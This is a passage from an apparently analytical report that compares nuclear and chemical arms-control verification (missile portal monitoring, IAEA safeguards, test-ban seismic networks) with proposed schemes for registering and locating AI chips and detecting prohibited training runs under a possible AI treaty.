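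INF monitoring at Votkinsk ended on 31 May 2001, when the treaty's inspection rights expired. American monitors stayed at the same gate under START, whose monitoring there had begun in January 1995. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *Continuous Portal Monitoring under the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START)* explains that they no longer used X-rays, but measured and inspected each canister and recorded the identifier on each missile. Under the INF Treaty, both countries would have lost the right to monitor if, after the second year, the Soviet Union had gone 12 months without assembling missiles that resembled banned ones.

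The monitors left when START expired in December 2009 and did not return under New START, which relied on identifiers, notifications and satellites to track new missiles. The change removed the only place where the United States had counted new mobile missiles for itself, although a ceiling on hundreds of weapons can tolerate a small error in A more easily than a total ban can.

### Chemical stockpiles

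The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, applied similar accounting to poison gas. Eight states declared stockpiles totalling about 72,000 tonnes to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). OPCW inspectors checked the declared stores and stayed at the destruction plants while they operated, because a container of liquid, unlike a missile, can be partly emptied without looking any different. The United States finished destroying the last of the declared stockpiles in July 2023.

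The convention also provides for challenge inspections of suspect sites. Anderson and McDonald (2017), in *Deter and Downsize*, point out that inspectors may then monitor every entry point for as long as the inspection lasts, to make sure nobody sneaks weapons out. Inspectors used the same method at Votkinsk, but over a longer period.

As with missiles, the account was only as reliable as the opening declaration. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons when it joined in 2013, and the last of the declared stock left the country in 2014. OPCW investigators later found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had used the nerve agent sarin in March 2017.

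### The warheads nobody counted

Arms-control treaties counted what was easy to count. Long-range bombers, missile submarines and intercontinental missiles are large, and by the late 1960s both superpowers could track them by satellite. Warheads are small and highly secret, so negotiators assigned each type of missile a fixed number of warheads, regardless of how many it actually carried. Anderson and McDonald stress that no treaty has ever required either country's total stockpile to be counted or reduced, or provided procedures for doing so. In 1997 the two sides agreed in principle to try to count weapons in the stockpile, but the effort failed.

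New START went a little further by requiring the parties to report the actual number of warheads on their missiles and allowing inspectors to check the number on a particular missile. Each bomber still counted as one warhead, however many it could carry, and warheads in storage did not count.

These exclusions limited what the treaty could prevent. The United States has up to 800 nuclear weapons available for its bombers and could load hundreds of them within days or weeks, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* (2026). Adding warheads to submarines would take many months because the boats have to return to port in turn. If both countries loaded everything they could, their deployed arsenals would nearly double. The treaty did slow such a breakout in one respect, by capping deployed and reserve launchers at 800 in total, since uncounted warheads are of limited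 use without launchers.

### Iraq's undeclared programme

Nuclear safeguards had a different gap. Until 1991 the IAEA concentrated on making sure that states did not misuse the facilities and material they had declared. After the Gulf War that year, it emerged that Iraq had built up a large secret weapons programme alongside its declared research, partly near the sites that inspectors were visiting.

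The Office of Technology Assessment's *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995), a study for the US Congress, attributes the failure to member states not giving the agency the political support or money to look for secret plants, rather than to careless inspectors. The agency could ask to inspect a suspicious undeclared site, but it needed the state's permission, and if the state refused, it could only turn to the UN Security Council. It also had no intelligence service to tell it where to look. The study concludes that ensuring there are no undeclared facilities is probably more important than further improving safeguards at declared ones, but warns that diversion from declared sites would become attractive if the checks there deteriorated.

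Iraq exploited the weakest of the four checks described at the start, the search for undeclared sites. Governments responded with the Additional Protocol, an optional agreement that extends declarations and inspections to some non-nuclear facilities and makes it much easier for the agency to investigate a suspect location.

### How good is the record?

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reviews how well such systems have detected violations. Baker found no known major failures in the strongest widely used systems, which are IAEA safeguards with an Additional Protocol, the inspection systems of the INF Treaty, START and New START, and the sensor network that detects nuclear tests. States made at most a few known attempts at serious violations under these systems, which detected them all. The older, weaker IAEA safeguards repeatedly missed undeclared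 facilities, although each weapons programme involved was either discovered or abandoned before it produced a bomb.

This record is encouraging but short. Suppose there were three serious attempts and the systems caught all three. A system that catches only 37 per cent of attempts would still catch three out of three about one time in twenty. The record can also include only violations that somebody eventually discovered, so a violation that was never detected would look like compliance.

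The INF Treaty collapsed in 2019 after the United States accused Russia of developing a banned cruise missile and Russia made accusations in return. Inspections had stopped in 2001, so the United States based its case on national intelligence. It detected the violation this way, but detecting it did not bring Russia back into compliance.

Baker also finds that every strong system grew out of a weaker one. IAEA safeguards covered only research reactors before they covered all of a state's nuclear facilities, and the United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before inspections of long-range ones. Baker therefore recommends starting AI verification with a limited system that governments can expand quickly.

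### New START without inspectors

The United States and Russia agreed to halt New START inspections during the COVID-19 pandemic, and Russia refused to resume them in 2022. In February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation, citing American support for Ukraine. Russia stopped sending data and notifications but said it would respect the treaty's limits, and the United States withheld its own data in response, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *The End of New START*.

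For the next three years, each side had to verify the other's compliance from a distance. Deep Cuts, a research project of American, Russian and German specialists, judges that satellites and other national means were probably enough to monitor the limits on launchers, but that the warhead limit was harder to check without notifications and inspections. Similarly, the United States saw no large-scale Russian activity above the limits, but the State Department (2025) could not determine whether Russia had stayed within the limit of 1,550 deployed warheads throughout 2024. It thought Russia might have exceeded that limit slightly for part of the year.

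New START expired on 5 February 2026. Russia had offered to observe its limits for another year, without verification, but the United States did not accept. On 19 November the American, Russian and Chinese presidents announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but their statement set out no steps towards limits (Arms Control Association, *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction*, 2026).

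Morić and Korda (2025), in *Inspections without Inspectors*, proposed a way to verify nuclear limits while neither side would let the other's inspectors in. The United States and Russia would keep New START's limits, resume exchanging data, and deliberately make their weapons visible to satellites. They could open silo doors as a satellite passes over, and paint codes on mobile launchers and bombers that are legible from space. Radar satellites, which also work at night and through cloud, could watch for unreported traffic around warhead stores. The United States and the Soviet Union had already observed the unratified SALT II agreement without on-site inspections until 1986, and START had obliged each side, on request, to open the roofs of its shelters and display its mobile launchers.

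Verification is again weakest for warheads. Morić and Korda suggest either going back to counting a fixed number of warheads for each launcher or uncovering the front of a missile during a satellite pass. A satellite could count the re-entry vehicles, the cones that carry the warheads, but could not tell real ones from decoys, so the count would give only a maximum. They accept that their scheme leaves more uncertainty than inspections would, but defend it as easier to negotiate and better than no verification. That trade-off seems good for silos and bombers, but less so for anything in storage.

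### What made these weapons countable

Counting worked best for objects that were large, distinctive, slow to produce and useful for only one purpose. Size determined how much each side could verify without the other's help. Even after New START's inspections stopped, governments could still track launchers, but their confidence about warheads declined within a year or two.

Inspectors had to look more closely when weapons were harder to tell apart. At most INF sites, they needed only a tape measure and a set of reference dimensions. At Votkinsk, a permitted missile resembled a banned one, so inspectors needed a permanent compound with an X-ray machine instead of a yearly visit. Serial numbers can partly make up for such resemblance because they distinguish one legitimate missile from another, but a party that builds a missile in secret will not register it.

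Monitoring was practical because missiles were produced slowly at a handful of known factories. Thirty people could check every large railcar leaving Votkinsk because missiles came out one at a time. If dozens of factories had been producing thousands of missiles a week, inspectors could have checked only a sample, and sampling can easily miss small violations.

Counts of intermediate-range missiles were easy to interpret because the missiles have no civilian use. Under the INF Treaty, finding one after the elimination deadline would have been enough to prove a violation, whatever its owner said it was for. Counts of uranium and plutonium are harder to interpret because both materials also fuel power stations. The IAEA may find exactly the declared amount in the declared place and still have to establish what the state is doing with it.

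## Chips and data centres as countable stocks

AI chips meet only some of the conditions that made missiles countable. They come from very few factories and carry serial numbers, but each one fits in a hand, and the factories make millions a year for customers with lawful uses. Inspectors would need a register of every chip's serial number, owner and location, and would have to check it by sampling. They could not weigh and measure each chip at a gate, as the Americans did with railcars at Votkinsk.

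No worldwide register of chips exists. The closest thing to a trial of one is the American effort since 2022 to keep advanced chips out of China, which has produced much evidence about how chips go missing.

### From the factory to the scrapheap

A chip register would use the same account as the missile treaties: the opening stock, plus additions, minus removals.

Additions to the stock of chips are the easiest part to track. Scher and Thiergart estimate that fewer than 20 fabrication plants are needed for AI chips. Inspectors at these plants could make sure that every finished chip is recorded, and compare the number of records with the number of silicon wafers processed. Ideally, each chip would also hold a secret cryptographic key that a remote computer could use to confirm the chip's identity.

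The chip then often changes hands several times. Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026) that a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller on its way to the user, and that each sale is an opportunity for smuggling. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes an older method, in which employees watched a production run and followed the sealed crates to their destination. This method is expensive and hard to use for millions of chips.

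A register could instead require both seller and buyer to report each transfer, so that a false report by one would conflict with the other's. Customs records already allow a crude version of this comparison. Juniewicz found in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Customs services can disagree for innocent reasons, such as how they classify goods in transit, but a sixfold difference is a good reason to investigate.

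When the chip reaches a data centre, the owner reports which building and server it is in. Inspectors can visit to check the report and leave cameras to show whether anyone removes the chip later.

Finally, the chip fails or becomes obsolete. Epoch AI thinks chips typically last between three and six years. If the world's 20.2 million frontier chips last five years on average, about 4 million will leave the register each year, or 11,000 a day. Inspectors under the INF Treaty had to account for 2,692 destroyed missiles in three years. Unlike a government destroying missiles, the owner of a failed chip has little reason to keep it for inspectors, and an owner could also hide the diversion of a working chip by recording it as failed. A register would therefore need some proof of disposal, perhaps from licensed scrapyards where inspectors examine a sample of each batch.

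### Checking a location from a distance

A chip's location can change between visits. Feldgoise and two colleagues compared five ways of checking it: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory software and geolocation. They required a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and judged that only two currently qualify: physical inspections and ping-based geolocation, which measures how long a signal takes to travel to the chip and back.

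In a ping, a trusted server sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its secret key and returns it, and the server measures the delay. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km in a millisecond, so the chip can be at most 100 km away for each millisecond of round-trip delay. If a server in Singapore gets its answer in 5 milliseconds, the chip is within 500 km. It cannot be on the Chinese island of Hainan, nearly 2,000 km away, because an answer from there would take about 20 milliseconds.

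A chip's owner can delay its reply to a server's ping but can't make the reply travel faster than light. A fast reply therefore proves that the chip is near the server, but a slow one doesn't prove that it is far away, so the verifier needs trusted servers near the places where chips are supposed to be. According to *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a comparison of the options by the think tank IAPS, this method is much less precise than satellite positioning but harder to falsify, and precise enough to help enforce export controls.

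The method depends on each chip's key staying secret. Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracted a chip's key could make the chip appear to be elsewhere. A chip may also fail to answer because it has broken, because its owner keeps it offline for good reasons, or because someone has smuggled it, and someone then has to check in person.

Feldgoise and his colleagues simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections never caught more diverted chips per dollar than pings did. They still want inspections as a follow-up, and say that pings have serious limitations. Inspections may also be affordable. Baker roughly estimated that they would cost about the same as the inspections states already accept for nuclear safeguards, or less.

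The American chip industry disputes that location checks are practical. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require a way to verify where exported chips are, and in March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". One of the bill's sponsors, Representative Bill Foster, says that Nvidia, a member of the association, told him in private that it could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026). Foster says Nvidia put nothing in writing, and the company did not respond to journalists' questions. His account agrees with IAPS, which found that pings could run on chips as software alone, at fairly low cost. A treaty would need stronger checks than those that are feasible against smugglers, because its verifier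 would have to assume that a government with skilled engineers and plenty of time might try to extract the keys.

### Checking a sample of the register

To test a register, inspectors pick entries at random and go to see whether the chips are there. Suppose that d of the N chips in the register are missing, and inspectors check n of them. Each check has a chance of d/N of hitting a missing chip, so

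P(at least one absence found) = 1 − (1 − d/N)ⁿ

If 1 per cent of the chips on a register are missing and inspectors check 300 at random, the chance of finding at least one missing chip is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent. The size of the register hardly matters. The formula allows the same chip to be picked twice, but if inspectors avoid repeats, the chance is 97 per cent for a register of 1,000 chips and 95 per cent for one of 20 million.

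However, a treaty has to limit the number of missing chips, not the percentage. The last column below uses the chips in the earlier 29-day example and a prohibited run of 10²⁶ FLOP.

| Share of the register missing | Checks for a 95 per cent chance of finding an absence | Missing chips, if the register lists 20 million | Time they would need for the prohibited run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 29 | 2 million | 1.4 days |
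| 1 per cent | 299 | 200,000 | 14 days |
| 0.1 per cent | 2,995 | 20,000 | 145 days |
| 0.01 per cent | 29,956 | 2,000 | 4 years |

About 3,000 checks would therefore probably reveal the loss of 20,000 chips, enough for a five-month run. If the world's stock grew tenfold, 20,000 chips would be a tenth as large a share of it, and inspectors would need about 30,000 checks.

These numbers assume that inspectors choose individual chips from the whole register. Checking many chips at a few sites is much cheaper, but far less effective against a clever violator. Suppose the chips are spread evenly over forty data centres, and all the missing 1 per cent come from one of them. Inspectors who visit three data centres and check 100 chips at each have a 7.5 per cent chance of visiting the one with missing chips. Pings avoid this problem because they cost about the same wherever the chip is.

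The formula also assumes that inspectors notice when a chip is missing. Allen's *Written Testimony* to a committee of the House of Representatives cites press reports that smugglers who were warned of an inspection have deceived inspectors with copied serial numbers. If a fraction β of the missing chips have convincing substitutes, d/N becomes (1 − β)d/N. When β is one half, the chance of finding at least one missing chip in 300 checks drops from 95 to 78 per cent. Short notice gives smugglers less time to prepare substitutes. Rehman (2026) notes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the bill's March text calls only for "periodic" audits, which would allow inspections on a fixed schedule. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the objection follows from the same reasoning that led nuclear inspectors to use random dates.

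Honest mistakes also complicate inspections. If unreported failures and clerical errors make 1 per cent of entries wrong in an ordinary year, inspectors should expect to find three chips missing in every 300 checks. They would then have to trace each missing chip or look for sites with unusually many missing.

Sampling cannot detect chips that were never registered, however well it is done. Inspectors draw their sample from the register, so a chip that is not on it cannot be selected, and 300 successful checks out of 300 are just as likely with a million secret chips as with none. Nuclear inspectors who concentrated on declared sites had this problem in Iraq. To find unregistered chips, a verifier has to compare the register with something outside it, such as wafer counts, trade records or the chips that inspectors see. A single chip with an unlisted number would show that the register is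 incomplete.

### How many chips the world has

Nobody knows exactly how many AI chips exist, and published estimates are out of date within months. Most come from Epoch AI, which bases them on company revenues, chip prices and manufacturers' statements. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, published in January 2026, put total capacity at more than 15 million H100 equivalents. Cuofano (2026) uses similar data in *The State of AI Compute* to estimate 21.3 million for the end of 2025.

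*US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports Epoch AI's finding that the 60 or so largest AI data centres had a capacity of about 12 million H100 equivalents in July, or 27 per cent of the world's deployed total. This implies a newer figure of roughly 44 million for the world total, which may be too high because some of those sites were still under construction.

Sales figures provide a check on the stock estimate from Liang's figures. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* reports that in the last quarter of 2025 Nvidia shipped 2.96 million H100 equivalents, Google 976,000, and AMD, Amazon and Huawei 579,000 between them, for a total of 4.5 million. Quarterly additions have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, as Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart report in *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Extrapolating at that rate gives production of about 13 million H100 equivalents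 in 2025 and 33 million in 2026. It would also put the stock at about 34 million in mid-2026, which is similar in scale to the 44 million from Liang's figures but 10 million lower.

The estimates in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* are uncertain, with most 90 per cent intervals spanning a factor of about two. *AI Chip Sales* tracks only the larger manufacturers and does not subtract retired chips, and it notes that some delivered chips are not yet installed. A total in H100 equivalents also differs from the number of physical chips, since one of Google's TPUv7 chips counts as about 2.3 H100 equivalents.

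Nvidia disclosed that it had shipped 3 million Blackwell-generation chips outside China by October 2025. Epoch AI's model had estimated 2.54 million, about 15 per cent too low. That is respectable for an outside estimate, and Epoch AI is more confident in its figures for Nvidia than in those for any other seller. But the difference is 460,000 chips, so a verifier could not use an estimate like this to detect that 20,000 were missing.

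### How many have been smuggled

Estimates of smuggling are even less certain. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a 90 per cent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100 equivalents smuggled to China by the end of 2025. The median is 660,000, about a third of China's total computing power. CNAS's *AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine U.S. National Security Interests* (2025) gives a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips for 2024 alone.

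The lower end is fairly solid, because indictments and press investigations already account for nearly 300,000 H100 equivalents. The upper end depends on how much smuggling is undetected, and Feldgoise points out that an undetected share of 50 per cent gives a very different total from one of 90 per cent. *Covert Compute* (Kondi 2026) uses Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data to identify several smuggling routes, including purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia.

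The Megaspeed case shows what a stock check looks like without a register. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, bought at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025 and rented many of them to Chinese firms. Late in 2025 the US government asked Nvidia to find them. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) reports that Nvidia located about 86,000 and could not find the other 50,000. Nvidia later said that it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all the chips, but it has not said how many it found there. Two of the eight data centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited told reporters they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Megaspeed denies smuggling.

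With 37 per cent of the chips missing, ten random checks would have had a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one missing chip. The discrepancy was easy to detect, but it was hard to establish what it meant, and outsiders have had to rely on the company that sold the chips for that. A register with an independent inspectorate would at least have produced a list of 50,000 serial numbers to look for.

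Registration would also reduce statistical uncertainty. The median estimate of 660,000 is about 3 per cent of the stock at the end of 2025. If every chip had been registered from the start and 3 per cent were missing, a random check of 3,000 would find about 90 missing and give a range of roughly 2.4 to 3.6 per cent for the whole stock. That range is much narrower than Epoch AI's, whose upper figure is more than five times its lower one.

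### Chips sold before the register

Any register would start with millions of chips already in use, whereas the first count under the INF Treaty covered 7,681 items. If the first count of chips missed 1 per cent of 20 million, 200,000 would remain outside the system, enough to complete a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in two weeks.

Concentrated ownership makes the first count easier. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimates, and all five presumably keep good inventories. According to Bogaart and colleagues, 72 per cent of the computing power shipped since 2022 went to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. The 29 per cent held outside these five companies, about 6 million H100 equivalents, is harder to count because it is spread over many cloud companies, universities, governments and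 resellers. It also includes the smuggled chips, whose owners would have to admit to an offence in order to register them.

Scher and colleagues propose that intelligence agencies and police forces search for existing chips using sales records, compulsory reporting, electricity data, challenge inspections and whistleblowers. Scher and Thiergart suggest that governments prepare now by tracking resales of high-end chips and offering small owners tax incentives or other support to move their chips into large data centres. They estimate that developing secure hardware and adding it to existing chips or servers would take one to three years, and that building it into new chips would take two to five years, including the time for the new chips to become most of the stock.

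Chips that predate a register matter somewhat less as they age and as total capacity grows. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* estimates that capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that pace, the older chips would make up only 9 per cent of capacity after two years. But their number would not fall until they began to fail, and an agreement that slowed chip production would also slow the decline in their share.

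### Buildings give warning

Unlike chips, a data centre cannot move, so inspectors who have found it once can always find it again. A large one also usually takes more than a year to build, which gives the verifier a chance to discover a violation before it begins. If analysts survey satellite images every three months and have a 30 per cent chance of recognizing a secret construction site each time, they have a 76 per cent chance of finding it during a year of building, before it opens.

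Analysts get much less warning of a new data centre if the building already exists. In 2024 xAI turned a disused factory in Memphis into a working cluster of 100,000 chips in about four months. The same surveys might give analysts only one look at a conversion that fast.

Outsiders can learn a lot about large sites without the owner's help. Cottier (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimates that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7 per cent of the capacity of the largest American one. But the 60 or so largest data centres hold only about a quarter of the world's AI computing power, so a verifier who watched all of them would still miss most of the stock.

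A verifier also can't tell from a data centre's appearance what it is being used for. An operator can switch a cluster from serving users to training a new model overnight by loading different software, without changing the building, the cooling or the number of chips. To know which is happening, the verifier has to monitor the workload itself.

Small sites are harder still, because developers can link them. Scher and Thiergart describe a run on 100,000 H100s split across 20 data centres of 5,000 chips each. They assume this costs 30 per cent more than a run at a single site, which a government determined to cheat could easily afford. If the extra cost were all chip time, the 29-day run would take 38 days.

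### Whether to track chips or search for buildings

Sites with around 5,000 H100s are the main reason Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for buildings. Such a site needs about 6 MW of electricity, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. About 500 data centres worldwide already had more than 10 MW in 2023, and the US Navy's reactors alone could supply many clusters of this size. The work chips do per watt also grows about 1.6-fold each year, so after four years the same computing capacity needs less than 1 MW.

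They add that a search for data centres would turn up many buildings that do little or no AI work. In 2024, when they wrote, more than 80 per cent of the electricity used by data centres went to work other than AI, and some of the buildings house classified government networks. Inspectors who got into one would only want to know whether it had AI chips and what the chips were doing. It is simpler to follow the chips from the few plants that make them.

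Smuggling complicates the last step. Few companies make the chips, but many handle them afterwards, and hundreds of thousands of chips have disappeared after leaving the factory. American officials have had to enforce export controls without a register, so these losses don't show how well one would work. They do mean that registration has to begin at the factory, before the first resale.

Small sites may also be easier to discover than Scher and Thiergart imply. If each of the 20 sites had an independent 10 per cent chance of being found in a given year, inspectors would have an 88 per cent chance of finding at least one. At 2 per cent each, the chance would be 33 per cent. Finding one site would leave 95 per cent of the chips running, but inspectors could read the serial numbers of the chips there and ask who had registered them, and where.

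That is a good reason to do both, which Scher and Thiergart also recommend. Each search can expose false entries in the other's records. Grunewald describes a case in which a Bangkok firm reportedly received at least $2.5 billion worth of AI servers, which would need more than 100 MW of data centre capacity. Thailand has only a few hundred megawatts in total. An official with lists of chip shipments and data centres could have seen that the stated destination was implausible.

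### Who is using the chip

Even a perfect register of chip locations would not show who controls the computing power. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in a Singapore server, which at the same location might be running cloud services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China.

For years, American export controls allowed Megaspeed to put Nvidia servers in Southeast Asian data centres and rent them to Alibaba. Grunewald explains that this was generally legal as long as neither the chips' owner nor its ultimate parent company had its headquarters in China. He estimates that rented and smuggled chips together probably make up almost half the AI computing power available to Chinese companies.

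A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. A server in Malaysia that needed no licence on 18 November might need one the next day, even though the server itself had not changed. Enforcing the rule means tracking rentals, which are events, as well as the stock of chips. That requires both customer records and chip locations, and a customer can change within minutes through an account held by somebody else.

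An AI treaty would face this problem whenever it limited individual countries or companies rather than the world as a whole. If a state promised to cap its use of computing power, inspectors could count every chip on its territory and still miss what it rented abroad.

### The limit of 16 chips

A register also needs a minimum size threshold, so that inspectors don't have to visit every university laboratory. Scher and colleagues' draft agreement would let anyone keep up to 16 H100 equivalents unmonitored. Inspectors would at first have continuing physical access to larger groups of chips. Later, tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips might allow fewer intrusive visits.

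The limit fits the agreement's training thresholds fairly well. Sixteen H100s running at half their 8-bit speed do 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. They would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP, the draft's threshold for requiring approval, and about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, where its ban begins. Someone could still combine several unmonitored groups of chips, so the limit makes a secret violation slower and more cumbersome but doesn't rule it out.

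If this limit counted chips, an owner could have 16 of Google's TPUv7s, which have the computing power of 37 H100s. Counting in H100 equivalents corrects for that by allowing only six TPUv7s. But 16 H100 equivalents would still get cheaper. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that computing power per dollar improves about 1.3-fold a year, which would reduce the price from $500,000 in 2025 to about $135,000 by 2030. Many more hospitals, laboratories and small companies would then exceed the limit, and the inspectorate would have to either visit them all or raise the limit.

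The conversion into H100 equivalents is also imperfect because it uses each chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers, which leaves out improvements in memory and in the links between chips. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year when raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. By that measure, the average H100 equivalent became nearly 1.8 times as useful.

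Better algorithms would probably do the most to weaken a limit on chips. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, 16 H100s could do in 2028 what took 432 of them in 2025, and a limit meant to hold capability constant would have to drop below a single H100. The draft agreement's restrictions on algorithm research are partly meant to prevent this.

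How much the erosion matters depends on the purpose of the agreement. Owners of the most chips also benefit from better algorithms, so they are likely to stay ahead of anyone with 16 chips. If a treaty is meant only to supervise the most capable models of the day, its parties could therefore keep monitoring the largest owners and let the threshold rise. Scher and colleagues want to prevent anyone from having certain capabilities, perhaps for decades, which requires lowering the threshold over time.

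## Detecting events: nuclear tests and training runs

A register of chips shows how much a party could compute, but a limit on training concerns what the party did with them. Governments have learned most about checking for prohibited events from bans on nuclear tests. A nuclear explosion releases its energy in a fraction of a second, so an inspector has practically no chance of being present at a secret one. Test bans can still work because instruments in other countries can detect the shaking and sound an explosion produces and the radioactive material it often leaks.

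The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, bans nuclear explosions of any size. It is not in force because nine of the 44 states that must ratify it have not done so, among them the United States, Russia and China. The organization preparing for its entry into force, the CTBTO, already runs most of a planned monitoring network of 337 facilities in 89 countries. The figures below come from the CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

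| Facilities | What they pick up | Planned | Certified by the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seismic stations | Shock waves in the ground | 170 | 155 |
| Hydroacoustic stations | Sound in the oceans | 11 | 11 |
| Infrasound stations | Sound in the air too low for people to hear | 60 | 54 |
| Radionuclide stations | Radioactive particles and gases | 80 | 73 |
| Radionuclide laboratories | Radioactivity in samples from the stations | 16 | 14 |

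The first three types of station locate a release of energy, and the radionuclide stations look for evidence that it was nuclear. CTBTO (2026) reports that all signatory states receive the location, time, depth and magnitude of a suspected explosion within hours. The network has detected every test North Korea has declared. The stations record day and night, so a violator cannot evade them by timing a test, as it could with occasional inspections. But the network needs constant upkeep. More than 130 stations needed maintenance or technical help in 2025, and the CTBTO's annual budget is about $130 million.

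*Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (Office of Technology Assessment, 1988) divides seismic monitoring into three tasks. The network has to detect an event, determine whether it was a nuclear explosion and, if the treaty limits the size of tests, estimate the yield (the energy released). In 1988, seismic networks could have detected and identified explosions below 1 kiloton if nobody tried to hide them. Smaller explosions are easier to hide, and more earthquakes and industrial blasts resemble them.

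Governments are still trying to improve their detection of low-yield nuclear tests. The United States set off conventional explosives underground for this purpose on 30 September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026). Trevithick (2026), in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, connects the experiment with allegations that China secretly conducts "decoupled" tests, in which the surroundings muffle the explosion.

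### Inspections before the traces fade

If the signals leave doubt, the treaty lets its members send inspectors to the site, and the state concerned cannot refuse them. The inspectors would have to hurry because, according to CTBTO's *On-site inspection*, aftershocks become rarer every day and some of the radioactive elements that could prove a violation decay quickly.

The treaty therefore sets deadlines in hours and days, listed in CTBTO's *Overview of an On-Site Inspection*. The organization's Executive Council has 96 hours to decide on an inspection request. The team must reach the country's border within six days of the request, and then has 72 hours to agree on a plan with its hosts, travel to the area and set up a base. Inspection can begin about nine days after the request. It normally ends within 60 days of approval, but the council can extend it by 70 days.

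The share of a radioactive substance that remains after t days is 2^(−t/h), where h is its half-life in days. Iodine-131 has a half-life of about eight days, so inspectors who start work after nine days would find 46 per cent of it left. By day 64, when a normal inspection has to end, only 0.4 per cent would remain. Argon-37, a gas that forms when an explosion irradiates the surrounding rock, has a half-life of 35 days, so 28 per cent would remain on day 64. Any delay between the explosion and the request reduces these shares further.

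Inspectors may also have to search up to 1,000 square kilometres, because seismic stations can't always locate an event precisely. Nobody can request an inspection until the treaty enters into force, so the organization currently has no right to send inspectors, even if its network detects a suspicious event.

### Three inspections or seven

A dispute over inspections had already prevented a complete test ban in 1963. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the United States wanted the right to visit the sites of some unidentified events. Time's *World Test Ban Chronology* records that in August 1960 the Soviet Union proposed three inspections a year, while the United States had suggested 20. The Soviet Union withdrew its offer in November 1961 and accused the West of wanting to send spies.

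Arthur Dean, who led the American delegation, explains in *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25* (1963) that the United States had wanted one inspection for every five unidentified events. Soviet scientists said there were no more than 60 such events a year in their country, which would have meant 12 inspections. American scientists thought there were many more, so the American delegation was prepared to ask for up to 20, enough for 100 events. In late 1962, partly because seismology had improved, Dean lowered the number to between eight and ten. The Soviet deputy foreign minister would not accept more than two or three.

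Dean objected that an allowance of two or three would amount to one in practice, because the United States would never want to be left without any and, after using the first, would argue endlessly about whether to use another.

The Soviet side came away believing that Dean had offered between two and four inspections. In *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, Kennedy (1963) corrected this and promised to accept reasonable precautions against spying by inspectors on their way to a site. Khrushchev answered that inspections were unnecessary and that he would allow two or three only for the sake of an agreement.

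The United States reduced its demand to seven inspections in February 1963. In April it was ready to pool them over several years, and *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, a press report, put the offer at 30 over seven years. In July Khrushchev withdrew even his offer of two or three, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. The treaty that the two countries and Britain signed in August banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground tests, the only kind that seemed to require inspectors on Soviet soil.

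Suppose one of the 60 unidentified events in a year is a secret test, and inspectors choose which events to visit at random. Three inspections have a 5 per cent chance of including the test, and seven have a 12 per cent chance. If five of the 60 events are secret tests, the chances of visiting at least one are 23 per cent with three inspections and 47 per cent with seven.

Inspectors would have done better than that, because they would not have chosen events at random. Kennedy pointed out that an unidentified event in a region without earthquakes would be highly suspicious, and inspectors would presumably have gone there first. Pooling the inspections over seven years would also have weakened Dean's objection, since the United States could have used several in a year with many unidentified events and still had some left.

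Daley (2026) concludes in *Proving the Negative* that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept, and that neither came from seismology. This is slightly unfair to Dean, because his earlier figures did rise and fall with the number of unidentified events, but no seismologist could have told him why one inspection for every five events was enough and one for every ten was not.

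### The 150-kiloton limit

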